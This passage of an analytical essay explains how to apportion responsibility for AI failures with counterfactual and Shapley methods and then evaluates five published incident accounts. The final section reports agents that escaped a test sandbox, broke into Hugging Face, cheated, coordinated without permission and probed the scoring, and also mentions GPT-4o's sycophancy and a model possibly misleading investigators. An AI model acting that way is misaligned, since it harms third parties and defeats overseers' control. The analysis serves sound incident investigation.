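The investigator usually doesn't know which rule a run followed, because that depends on the run's random draw. One option is to assume that each run's noise amounts to a hidden number between 0 and 100, and that the run fails under every combination whose failure rate is above that number. For example, a run with the hidden number 30 would fail with the new checkpoint and new prompt (44% failure rate) but not with the new checkpoint and higher temperature (14%).

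With all three changes in place, 62 of every 100 runs fail. The assumption sorts them into five groups:

| Hidden number | Runs | The run fails | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 2 | under every combination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–8 | 6 | whenever T is in place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–14 | 6 | with T and either P or S | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 14–44 | 30 | with T and P | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 44–62 | 18 | only with all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
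| Average over the 62 failures | | | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The prompt's average, for example, is (3 + 30 + 18) / 62 = 0.82. These averages are expected degrees of responsibility for a failed run whose hidden number nobody knows. They add up to 2.13, so they aren't shares either. If the investigator instead calculates Shapley values for each of the 62 runs and adds them up, she gets 31 for the checkpoint, 22 for the prompt and 7 for the temperature, the same figures as when she divided the 60-point rise.

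### Blame and what people knew

Chockler and Halpern use the same kind of average to define the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what a person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

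The prompt's author can therefore have much less blame than the prompt has responsibility. If she expected the retailer to keep the old checkpoint, her degree of blame is 0, because the new prompt makes no difference with that checkpoint. If she knew about the other two changes and had seen the response table, her degree of blame is 0.51. This is lower than the prompt's responsibility of 0.82 because, before the run, she also had to consider the 38 runs in 100 that don't fail.

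People can dispute which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Based on what the doctor believed, his blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer could argue that he should have known about the danger, which is well documented, and checked the patient's blood pressure. Based on what he should have believed, his blame is high. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use what the person believed beforehand, what they should have believed, or what they believed afterwards. For the refund, much may depend on whether the vendor had warned the prompt's author about the new checkpoint.

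The definition doesn't cover everything people mean by blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and available alternatives, though they consider both necessary for a moral judgment.

### What the failure rates leave open

The hidden number is an assumption that the failure rates can't confirm. It implies that a change that raises the failure rate never prevents a failure. The higher temperature raises the rate from 44% to 62%, so out of every 100 runs, the 44 that fail at the old temperature would also fail at the higher one, along with 18 others. But a higher temperature makes the model choose different tokens, which in some runs could prevent a refund it would otherwise have paid.

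The probability of necessity allows for this. It is the probability that a failure that did occur would not have occurred without the factor. To calculate it for the temperature, the investigator would need to know how many runs fail at both temperatures. From the failure rates, she can work out only that the number is between 6 and 44 in every 100. It is at most 44 because only 44 runs fail at the old temperature. It is at least 6 because 44 failures at the old temperature and 62 at the higher one add up to 106, which is 6 more than the number of runs. Between 18 and 56 of the 62 failures would therefore not have occurred at the old temperature, so the probability of necessity is between 0.29 and 0.90.

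In general, if the failure rate is p with the factor and q without it, the probability of necessity is at least

(p − q) / p

and at most (1 − q) / p, or 1 if that is smaller. These are bounds that Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published in 2000, in the form that applies when an experimenter controls the factor. The investigator can compare them with the result of rerunning the failed case with fresh noise, as if the first run revealed nothing about the second:

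| Assumption about the same run without the factor | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factor never prevents a failure | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| The run gets fresh noise | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| As few runs as possible fail both ways | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

She can conclude from the rates alone that the refund almost certainly needed the new checkpoint and probably needed the new prompt. She can't tell from them whether it more likely than not needed the higher temperature. Running each combination another 10,000 times would make the rates more precise but would not settle this, because each run happens at only one temperature.

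Chockler and Halpern make a similar assumption in an example about damages. Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises the risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. His neighbour Glenn then catches a cold, at a cost of $300. They assume that 20% of people would catch a cold with or without the spraying, 10% only with it and 70% in neither case. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. They say that other causal models could also fit the story. The rates would be the same if the spraying protected the 20% who would otherwise have fallen ill and gave colds to a different 30%. Joe would then have caused every cold and would owe $300. Such a pattern is far-fetched for insecticide but less so for sampling temperature.

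### Replaying a run with the same noise

An investigator who can recover a run's noise can replay the run under other settings. Chatzi and colleagues make this possible by saving the state of the random number generator at each token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* also covers texts whose noise nobody saved. Its method randomly draws noise values that would have made the original model choose the same tokens, then uses them to generate text from a changed model. Many sets of noise values fit the same text, so the investigator gets a range of possible texts and can count how many contain the failure.

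An investigator can apply this method to changes in training as well as prompts. In one experiment, researchers edited the weights of GPT2-XL, an older language model, to make it place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris and generated each again with the edited weights and the inferred noise. The Louvre was now in Rome in 54.6% of the sentences and still in Paris in the rest. An investigator could use the same method to estimate how many refunds would still have gone out under the old checkpoint. She would need the probabilities that both checkpoints give to every token in the vocabulary, so the method suits models whose weights she can download.

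The result also depends on how the sampler turns noise into tokens. Suppose the assistant's next token determines whether it asks a question, pays the refund or declines. The old prompt gives these options probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the new prompt gives them 10%, 60% and 30%. The assistant has paid the refund under the new prompt. The probability that it would not have done so under the old prompt varies with the sampler:

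| How the sampler uses its noise | Probability of no refund under the old prompt |
|---|---|
| A separate noise value for each option, as in Chatzi and colleagues' method | 50% |
| One random number, with the options laid along a line in the order refund, ask, decline | 50% |
| One random number, with the order ask, refund, decline | 67% |
| Fresh noise for the second run | 70% |

In the third row, numbers from 10 to 70 on the line produce a refund under the new prompt, and numbers from 50 to 80 produce one under the old prompt. Only a third of the numbers that produce a refund under the new prompt, those from 50 to 70, would also produce one under the old prompt.

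All four samplers pay refunds at the same rates under each prompt, so an experiment that only counts refunds can't distinguish them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* points out that, in general, two causal models can predict the same effect for every intervention but different outcomes for what would have happened in a particular case.

Chatzi and colleagues chose their sampler partly for its counterfactual stability, which means that it replaces the original token with another only if the other's probability has risen relative to the original's. The sampler in the third row violates this. With a random number of 75, the assistant declines under the new prompt but pays the refund under the old one, even though switching to the old prompt halves the probability of a refund and reduces the probability of declining by only a third. The order of a list could then decide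 whether the prompt's author was responsible, which would be odd.

The choice of stability still needs to be justified. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that its suitability depends on the application and who found cases where it permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. The guarantee also doesn't hold in general with top-k or top-p sampling. The defence in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* rests mainly on the precedent that psychologists have used models of this form to describe human choices since the 1920s.

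The choice of sampler can also favour one side in a dispute. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this kind of replay always raises the probability of the token the model produced. In the example, the model under the old prompt pays a refund in 30% of fresh runs but in 50% of replays of a run that ended in a refund. For a single token, this kind of replay therefore makes the new prompt look less necessary than fresh runs do.

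Small differences accumulate over a whole conversation. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same sampling noise. The opening stayed the same, but Lyra loses everything she loves, while Maeve is reunited with a lost sweetheart. Across 4,000 altered answers to users' questions, text generated with the original noise was closer to the original answer than text generated with fresh noise. This is evidence that the method preserves something of the original run, but it can't show that the replay is what would have happened, because nobody can observe that.

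An investigator who replays a failed refund run should state which noise model she used and try more than one. If the refund disappears with the old checkpoint under every noise model she tries, her conclusion doesn't depend on that choice.

### How people assign responsibility

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments follow Chockler and Halpern's formula. *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) had 69 people play a game in teams with three computer players. Everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. Under one rule, the team lost if any player was off by more than 2. Under another, it won if at least one player was exactly right. A third rule added up the players' errors. After each of ten rounds, participants rated how responsible each player was for the result.

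The ratings had a median correlation of 0.61 with the degree of responsibility. The correlation was 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for a rule that matches responsibility to the size of a player's error. The degree-of-responsibility formula best fitted 52 of the 69 participants, and the error rule best fitted the other 17. But participants also gave more blame for larger errors when the size didn't affect the result, which the formula doesn't predict.

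Lagnado and colleagues describe another experiment, which shows that people don't simply divide a fixed amount of blame. A team of four could win only if C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. In two of the rounds, A and two other players failed. People blamed A more when C was the only player who succeeded than when B was. The formula predicts this difference, giving A a grade of 1/2 when only C succeeded and 1/4 when only B did. If people had split the blame equally among those who failed, A would have received a third both times.

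The same experiment revealed a weakness in the formula. When all four players failed, the formula gives each of them 1/3, but people blamed C and D more than A and B. A becomes decisive only if C and D both succeed, while C becomes decisive if D and either A or B succeed. The formula counts only the smallest number of changes needed to make a player decisive, so having a second path does not raise C's score. The researchers proposed an extended formula that accounts for the additional paths.

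Lagnado and colleagues then tested with 40 people whether responsibility also depends on how important a player seems before anyone has acted. They compared teams in which all four players had to succeed with teams in which one success was enough. When all four players fail, the formula gives player A a grade of 1/4 in the first kind of team and 1 in the second. But people held A more responsible in the first kind, where everyone had known from the start that the team needed A to succeed.

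Across all situations in the experiment, the formula's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.77. Adding a measure of how important the player was beforehand raised the correlation to 0.90. Combining that measure with the but-for test instead gave 0.89, so the experiment provides little evidence for the exact values 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. It provides better evidence that being close to decisive matters. In one set of situations with the same team rules, player A's average rating was 48 when two other changes would have made A decisive, 58 when one would have, and 82 or 90 when A was already decisive.

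These were simple games played by people with the same goal, and the results describe how people assign responsibility, which may not be how they should. The results are still relevant to an investigator who reports grades, because a manager who thinks everything depends on the checkpoint may blame it more than the formula does, whatever happened in the run.

### Dividing and weighting the variables

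A factor's grade can depend on how someone divides the situation into variables. Chockler and Halpern show this with the 11–0 vote. If one variable represents the first voter and a second represents the other ten together, changing the second variable counts as one change, and the first voter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

The refund has the same problem. In a run that fails with the new checkpoint and either of the other changes, the temperature has a grade of 1/2. If the new prompt consists of two edits, either of which would have been enough, the investigator has to undo both before the temperature becomes decisive, and its grade drops to 1/3. The checkpoint's grade stays at 1 however she divides the prompt, because she doesn't have to undo any other change to make it decisive, but its Shapley value would change.

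Lagnado and colleagues reply that people who disagree about responsibility often disagree about the right causal model, so a measure should reflect that disagreement. This reply works when the more detailed model contains new information. In another version of the rock-throwing example, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The measure gives each of them 1/2 if the model records only who threw, but gives Billy 0 if the model also records whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, we might learn from a detailed log that the assistant paid the refund because of an instruction in the prompt, before the temperature had made any difference. But grouping ten voters into one variable adds no information about the election, so the reply doesn't justify the change from 1/6 to 1/2. Lagnado and colleagues also suspect that people are good at constructing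 causal models that favour their own side.

The formula also counts every change equally, whether it means restoring an old temperature or retraining a model. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving the variables weights and defining the degree of responsibility as

weight of the factor / (weight of the factor + weight of the other changes needed)

They say suitable weights would solve the problem with the grouped voters. The obvious weight for a group of ten is 10, which gives the first voter a responsibility of 1/11. A weight of 5 would restore the 1/6, but someone would choose 5 only if they already wanted that answer.

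Their other example is a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They want the first person to have more responsibility. They say the unweighted formula gives each person 1/2, but by their own definition it should give each 1, because removing either load alone would have kept the porch standing. Weights don't help here, since each load is already decisive without any other change. If either load alone had been enough to break the porch, the weighted grades would be 0.9 and 0.1.

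Chockler and Halpern admit that cases graded 1 can still differ. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both get 1, although the second might reasonably feel less responsible. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure, and mention work on an alternative that uses the Shapley value.

### Other ways to grade a cause

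Some psychologists measure responsibility by changes in probability, which suits systems with a random draw. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, review several such models. Marilynn Brewer's model subtracts the probability of the outcome without the cause from its probability with the cause. For the refund, this gives differences of 60, 48 and 18 points, the same as Northcott's formula.

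Barbara Spellman's model instead measures how much each event changed the probability of the outcome when it happened. In one scenario, two people win $1,000 each if their coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. Jones's toss leaves the chance of winning at 50%, while Cooper's reduces it to zero. 92% of participants thought Jones would blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones. If the retailer had introduced the checkpoint first, then the prompt, then the temperature, Spellman's model would give them 6, 36 and 18 points. The model can't explain why people blame someone who deliberately wets a road more than they blame the rain. It also fails when someone drinks a lethal poison and is then shot dead before it works. The poison had already made death almost certain, but people consider the shot the more important cause.

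The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees base their degrees of causation on whether a factor is a necessary member of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. If a run fails when the new checkpoint is combined with either the prompt change or the temperature change, three sets are sufficient: checkpoint and prompt, checkpoint and temperature, and all three together. The checkpoint is necessary in all three, while the prompt and the temperature are each necessary in one. Counting these memberships and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives the checkpoint 60%. Counting only the two smallest sets gives it 50%, and its Shapley value is 67%.

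## Judging the apportionment in a published investigation

Companies have published several accounts of why one of their AI systems failed. The five discussed here list causes without giving any of them a share. A reader can still check how much evidence supports each item on the list by asking six questions:

1. What quantity does the account explain? It could be a rise in the failure rate, the variation across conditions or a single failed run. Companies often publish a count instead, such as the number of requests that a fault reached, which doesn't measure how much harm the fault did.
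2. What is each factor compared with? Blaming a new prompt means one thing if the alternative is the previous prompt and another if it is a better one.
3. Which factors did the investigators vary, and which did they only name? Restoring the old prompt and counting failures is a test. Pointing out that training rewarded obedience is a hypothesis, even if it is a plausible one.
4. Did they run combinations? In the refund case, adding one change at a time to the old system finds only 6 of the 60 points.
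5. On what scale do they report the effect? A hundredfold drop could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%.
6. How uncertain is the result? The answer should cover the number of runs, mistakes in scoring and, for claims about training, the variation between training seeds.

### Several training changes in one update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

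Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer list. The update had combined changes including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part".

The reference setting is clear because OpenAI went back to the previous version of the model. The rollback can show that the update as a whole made a difference, but not what each part did. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and says each of these had looked beneficial on its own. But it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so those results don't show whether any single change made the model more sycophantic.

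OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That suggests an interaction, but additive effects could have looked the same to users. Suppose 5% of the old version's answers were sycophantic and each of three changes added 5 points. Any one change would have raised the rate to 10%, which people might not have noticed, and all three would have raised it to 20%. To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes. With three seeds for each, that would take 24 training runs.

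OpenAI also changed the system prompt before it began the rollback, to reduce much of the harm quickly. Someone who knew only about this repair might conclude that the old prompt had been the problem, although the update had changed the model's training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* then promised improvements to both training techniques and system prompts. Companies make repairs wherever they are quick or effective, so where they make one is weak evidence of where the cause lies.

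### Blaming the instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, published antisemitic posts. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI attributed the posts to a 7 July update that brought back a set of outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI said that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The company blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

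xAI therefore varied the factor it blamed, which OpenAI did not report doing for the separate parts of its update. But the passage gives no failure rates or numbers of runs, and it doesn't say whether each line was harmful alone or only together with the others. xAI also said that the instructions made Grok reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech. At least some of the posts therefore depended on what users had written as well as on the instructions.

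The statement also called the root cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is reasonable if it means that the update changed the instructions and not the model. The claim that the model's training made no difference to the posts would be much stronger, and removing lines from the prompt can't establish it.

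Suppose the three lines raised the rate of antisemitic posts from 0% to 5% with Grok's model. With a differently trained model, the same lines might also have raised it to 5%, or they might have had no effect. xAI's ablations would give the same results in both cases, because they would test only its own model. To distinguish the two cases, xAI would have to give the same instructions and threads to another checkpoint.

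In the refund case, restoring the old prompt proves that the new one made a difference, but an investigator who stopped there would not learn that the new prompt is harmless with the old checkpoint. This also matters in practice for xAI, because if other models would have ignored the three lines, removing them leaves Grok vulnerable to the next badly written instruction.

### A fault in the sampling software

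Users of Anthropic's Claude models complained about worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three software faults. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. The third affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one.

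The third fault was in the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, which is part of sampling but separate from the sampling settings and the random draw. If a customer had used the same temperature and top-p before and after the fault appeared, an investigator comparing the recorded settings would have found no difference. A list of factors should therefore include this software. The fault was also hard to reproduce, because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

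The failure arose from an interaction between an old bug and a new repair. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a different sampling problem. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause of that problem and removed the workaround, which Anthropic says had been hiding the bug in the approximate method. The visible harm required both the bug and the removal of the workaround. An account that named only the August change would be accurate about what had changed but would omit the older bug.

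According to the postmortem, the routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

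These percentages measure how many requests and people the fault reached. They don't show how much worse the answers to misrouted requests were, or how many would have been poor anyway, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of the complaints the routing fault caused.

The published figures do allow a rough division of a narrower quantity, the share of requests that went to the wrong servers. If no requests would have been misrouted without the fault, however Anthropic distributed them, then 0.8 of the 16 percentage points in the worst hour came from the fault alone, and 15.2 needed both the fault and the change of 29 August. The Shapley value splits those 15.2 points equally, which would give 8.4 points to the fault and 7.6 to the change. But the 16% comes from the worst hour and the 0.8% from ordinary traffic weeks earlier, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the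 change.

Anthropic's engineers couldn't reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the new sampling code there as a precaution, so a rollback in a company's timeline isn't always evidence that the change did harm. Repairs for all three faults also began between 2 and 4 September, so it would be hard to tell from user complaints alone which repair had helped.

### Three changes to a coding product

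In April 2026 Anthropic explained another series of complaints, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes:

| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
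| Prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the three changes as overlapping. By Anthropic's dates, only the first two, the lower effort and the bug, were in place at the same time, for about twelve days. Anthropic added the prompt instruction after reversing both. An investigator dividing the complaints would therefore need to test the lower effort and the bug together, but not all three changes at once.

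The evidence is best for the prompt instruction, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of testing before the release found no problem. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Testing the instruction on two models is a step towards the response table in the refund case. The effect was about the same on both, so nothing here suggests that it depended on the checkpoint. Anthropic added the instruction while preparing for Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor, and released the two on the same day. The instruction also lowered the older model's score, so it could do harm without the new checkpoint. This weakens the argument that the new model was the real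 cause of the drop because it had prompted the instruction.

The size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks were in the one that showed the drop. If a model solves about 60% of 500 tasks, and engineers run each task once under each prompt with independent runs, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 6 points. Chance could then explain a drop of 3 points, especially if someone picked it out from many evaluations. A similar drop for a second model makes chance less likely. The 3% could also mean either percentage points or a proportion of the score.

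Anthropic also says that the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing one line from the full prompt measures that line's effect when all the others are present. To show that the combination mattered, the engineers would also have to add the line to a prompt without those other changes and find a smaller effect. Anthropic reports no such comparison.

The second cause shows how the choice of test conditions can hide a failure. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public.

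### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several contributing factors. The agents looked for ways to cheat, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The test also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

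Neither account assigns any factor a share of the failure, but some of the published figures could easily be mistaken for shares. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

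That is strong evidence that unsolved tasks were associated with the unauthorised communication, but it doesn't mean that impossible tasks were 93% responsible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer, and an agent with no solution has more reason to use all the reasoning it is allowed. Running the same agents without the 198 tasks would show how much misbehaviour remained.

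Another figure comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

These percentages are shares of the agents that joined in, so they depend on how many agents OpenAI started on each model. If it started 19 agents on the research model for every one on GPT-5.6 Sol, both models joined in at the same rate. METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. Without the total for each model, a reader can't tell how much more likely one was to join in than the other.

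After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. This was the closest OpenAI came to rerunning the failure under changed conditions. OpenAI says this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the system prompt and harness from its products.

A drop of that size would be far larger than any other effect reported in these five cases, and is good evidence that the test conditions mattered. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also gives no failure rates, and the word "can" leaves unclear whether the drop was typical. In its technical report, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, its coding agent, in another.

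Anyone who claims a hundredfold drop also needs many runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs with the plain prompt and in none of 1,000 runs with the production prompt and harness. At 95% confidence, the true rate in the second group could still be as high as 0.3%, so these results would only establish a drop of at least about 33-fold.

The result also doesn't rule out the model's training as a cause, since a model trained differently might have behaved well even with the plain prompt. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had increased over the run. Training had rewarded some of these attempts. OpenAI concludes only that this may have made the later behaviour more likely. That caution is appropriate, because it reports no comparison run without those rewards and no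 repeat with another seed.

METR didn't settle this either, because its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests from other agents. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR called for investigations of how agents' motives arise from training and deployment conditions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

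The two organisations also describe the agents' aims differently. OpenAI calls attempts to find solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them, because they already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that many agents continued for this reason after finding the correct answer. The difference matters for repairs, because hiding the solutions would do little about agents that wanted to understand the scoring.

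METR is unusually open about its uncertainty. It had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and METR says it can't rule out that the model deliberately misled the investigators.

OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. OpenAI can check whether the system flags the recorded activity, but it can't check how people would have responded to the alert. On 27 June, responders traced an earlier alert to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

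### Comparing the evidence

| Case | What investigators varied | Combinations reported | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | The whole update | None | None given |
| Grok, 2025 | Lines of the instructions | None | None given |
| Claude, 2025 | Parts of the serving software | Old workaround and sampling bug | Only the share of requests reached |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Lines of the prompt | The same prompt test on two models | 3% on one evaluation |
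| Hugging Face, 2026 | Prompt and harness together | None | Over 100-fold, without rates |

The Claude Code investigation has the best evidence for the effect of a single factor, because engineers isolated one instruction, tested it on two models and published a figure. The Hugging Face test found a much larger effect but doesn't show whether it came from the prompt or the harness. xAI's account supports a claim about which lines did harm, but not about how much harm they did. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o supports a claim about the update as a whole.

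The accounts of GPT-4o and the Hugging Face incident both point to training, but neither reports a model retrained without the suspected cause. Their evidence comes from timing, training records and plausible mechanisms. Companies have experimental evidence about prompts, because an engineer can delete a line and rerun a test in an afternoon. A reader who gives more weight to tested causes than to untested ones will therefore tend to blame the prompt too much and the training too little.
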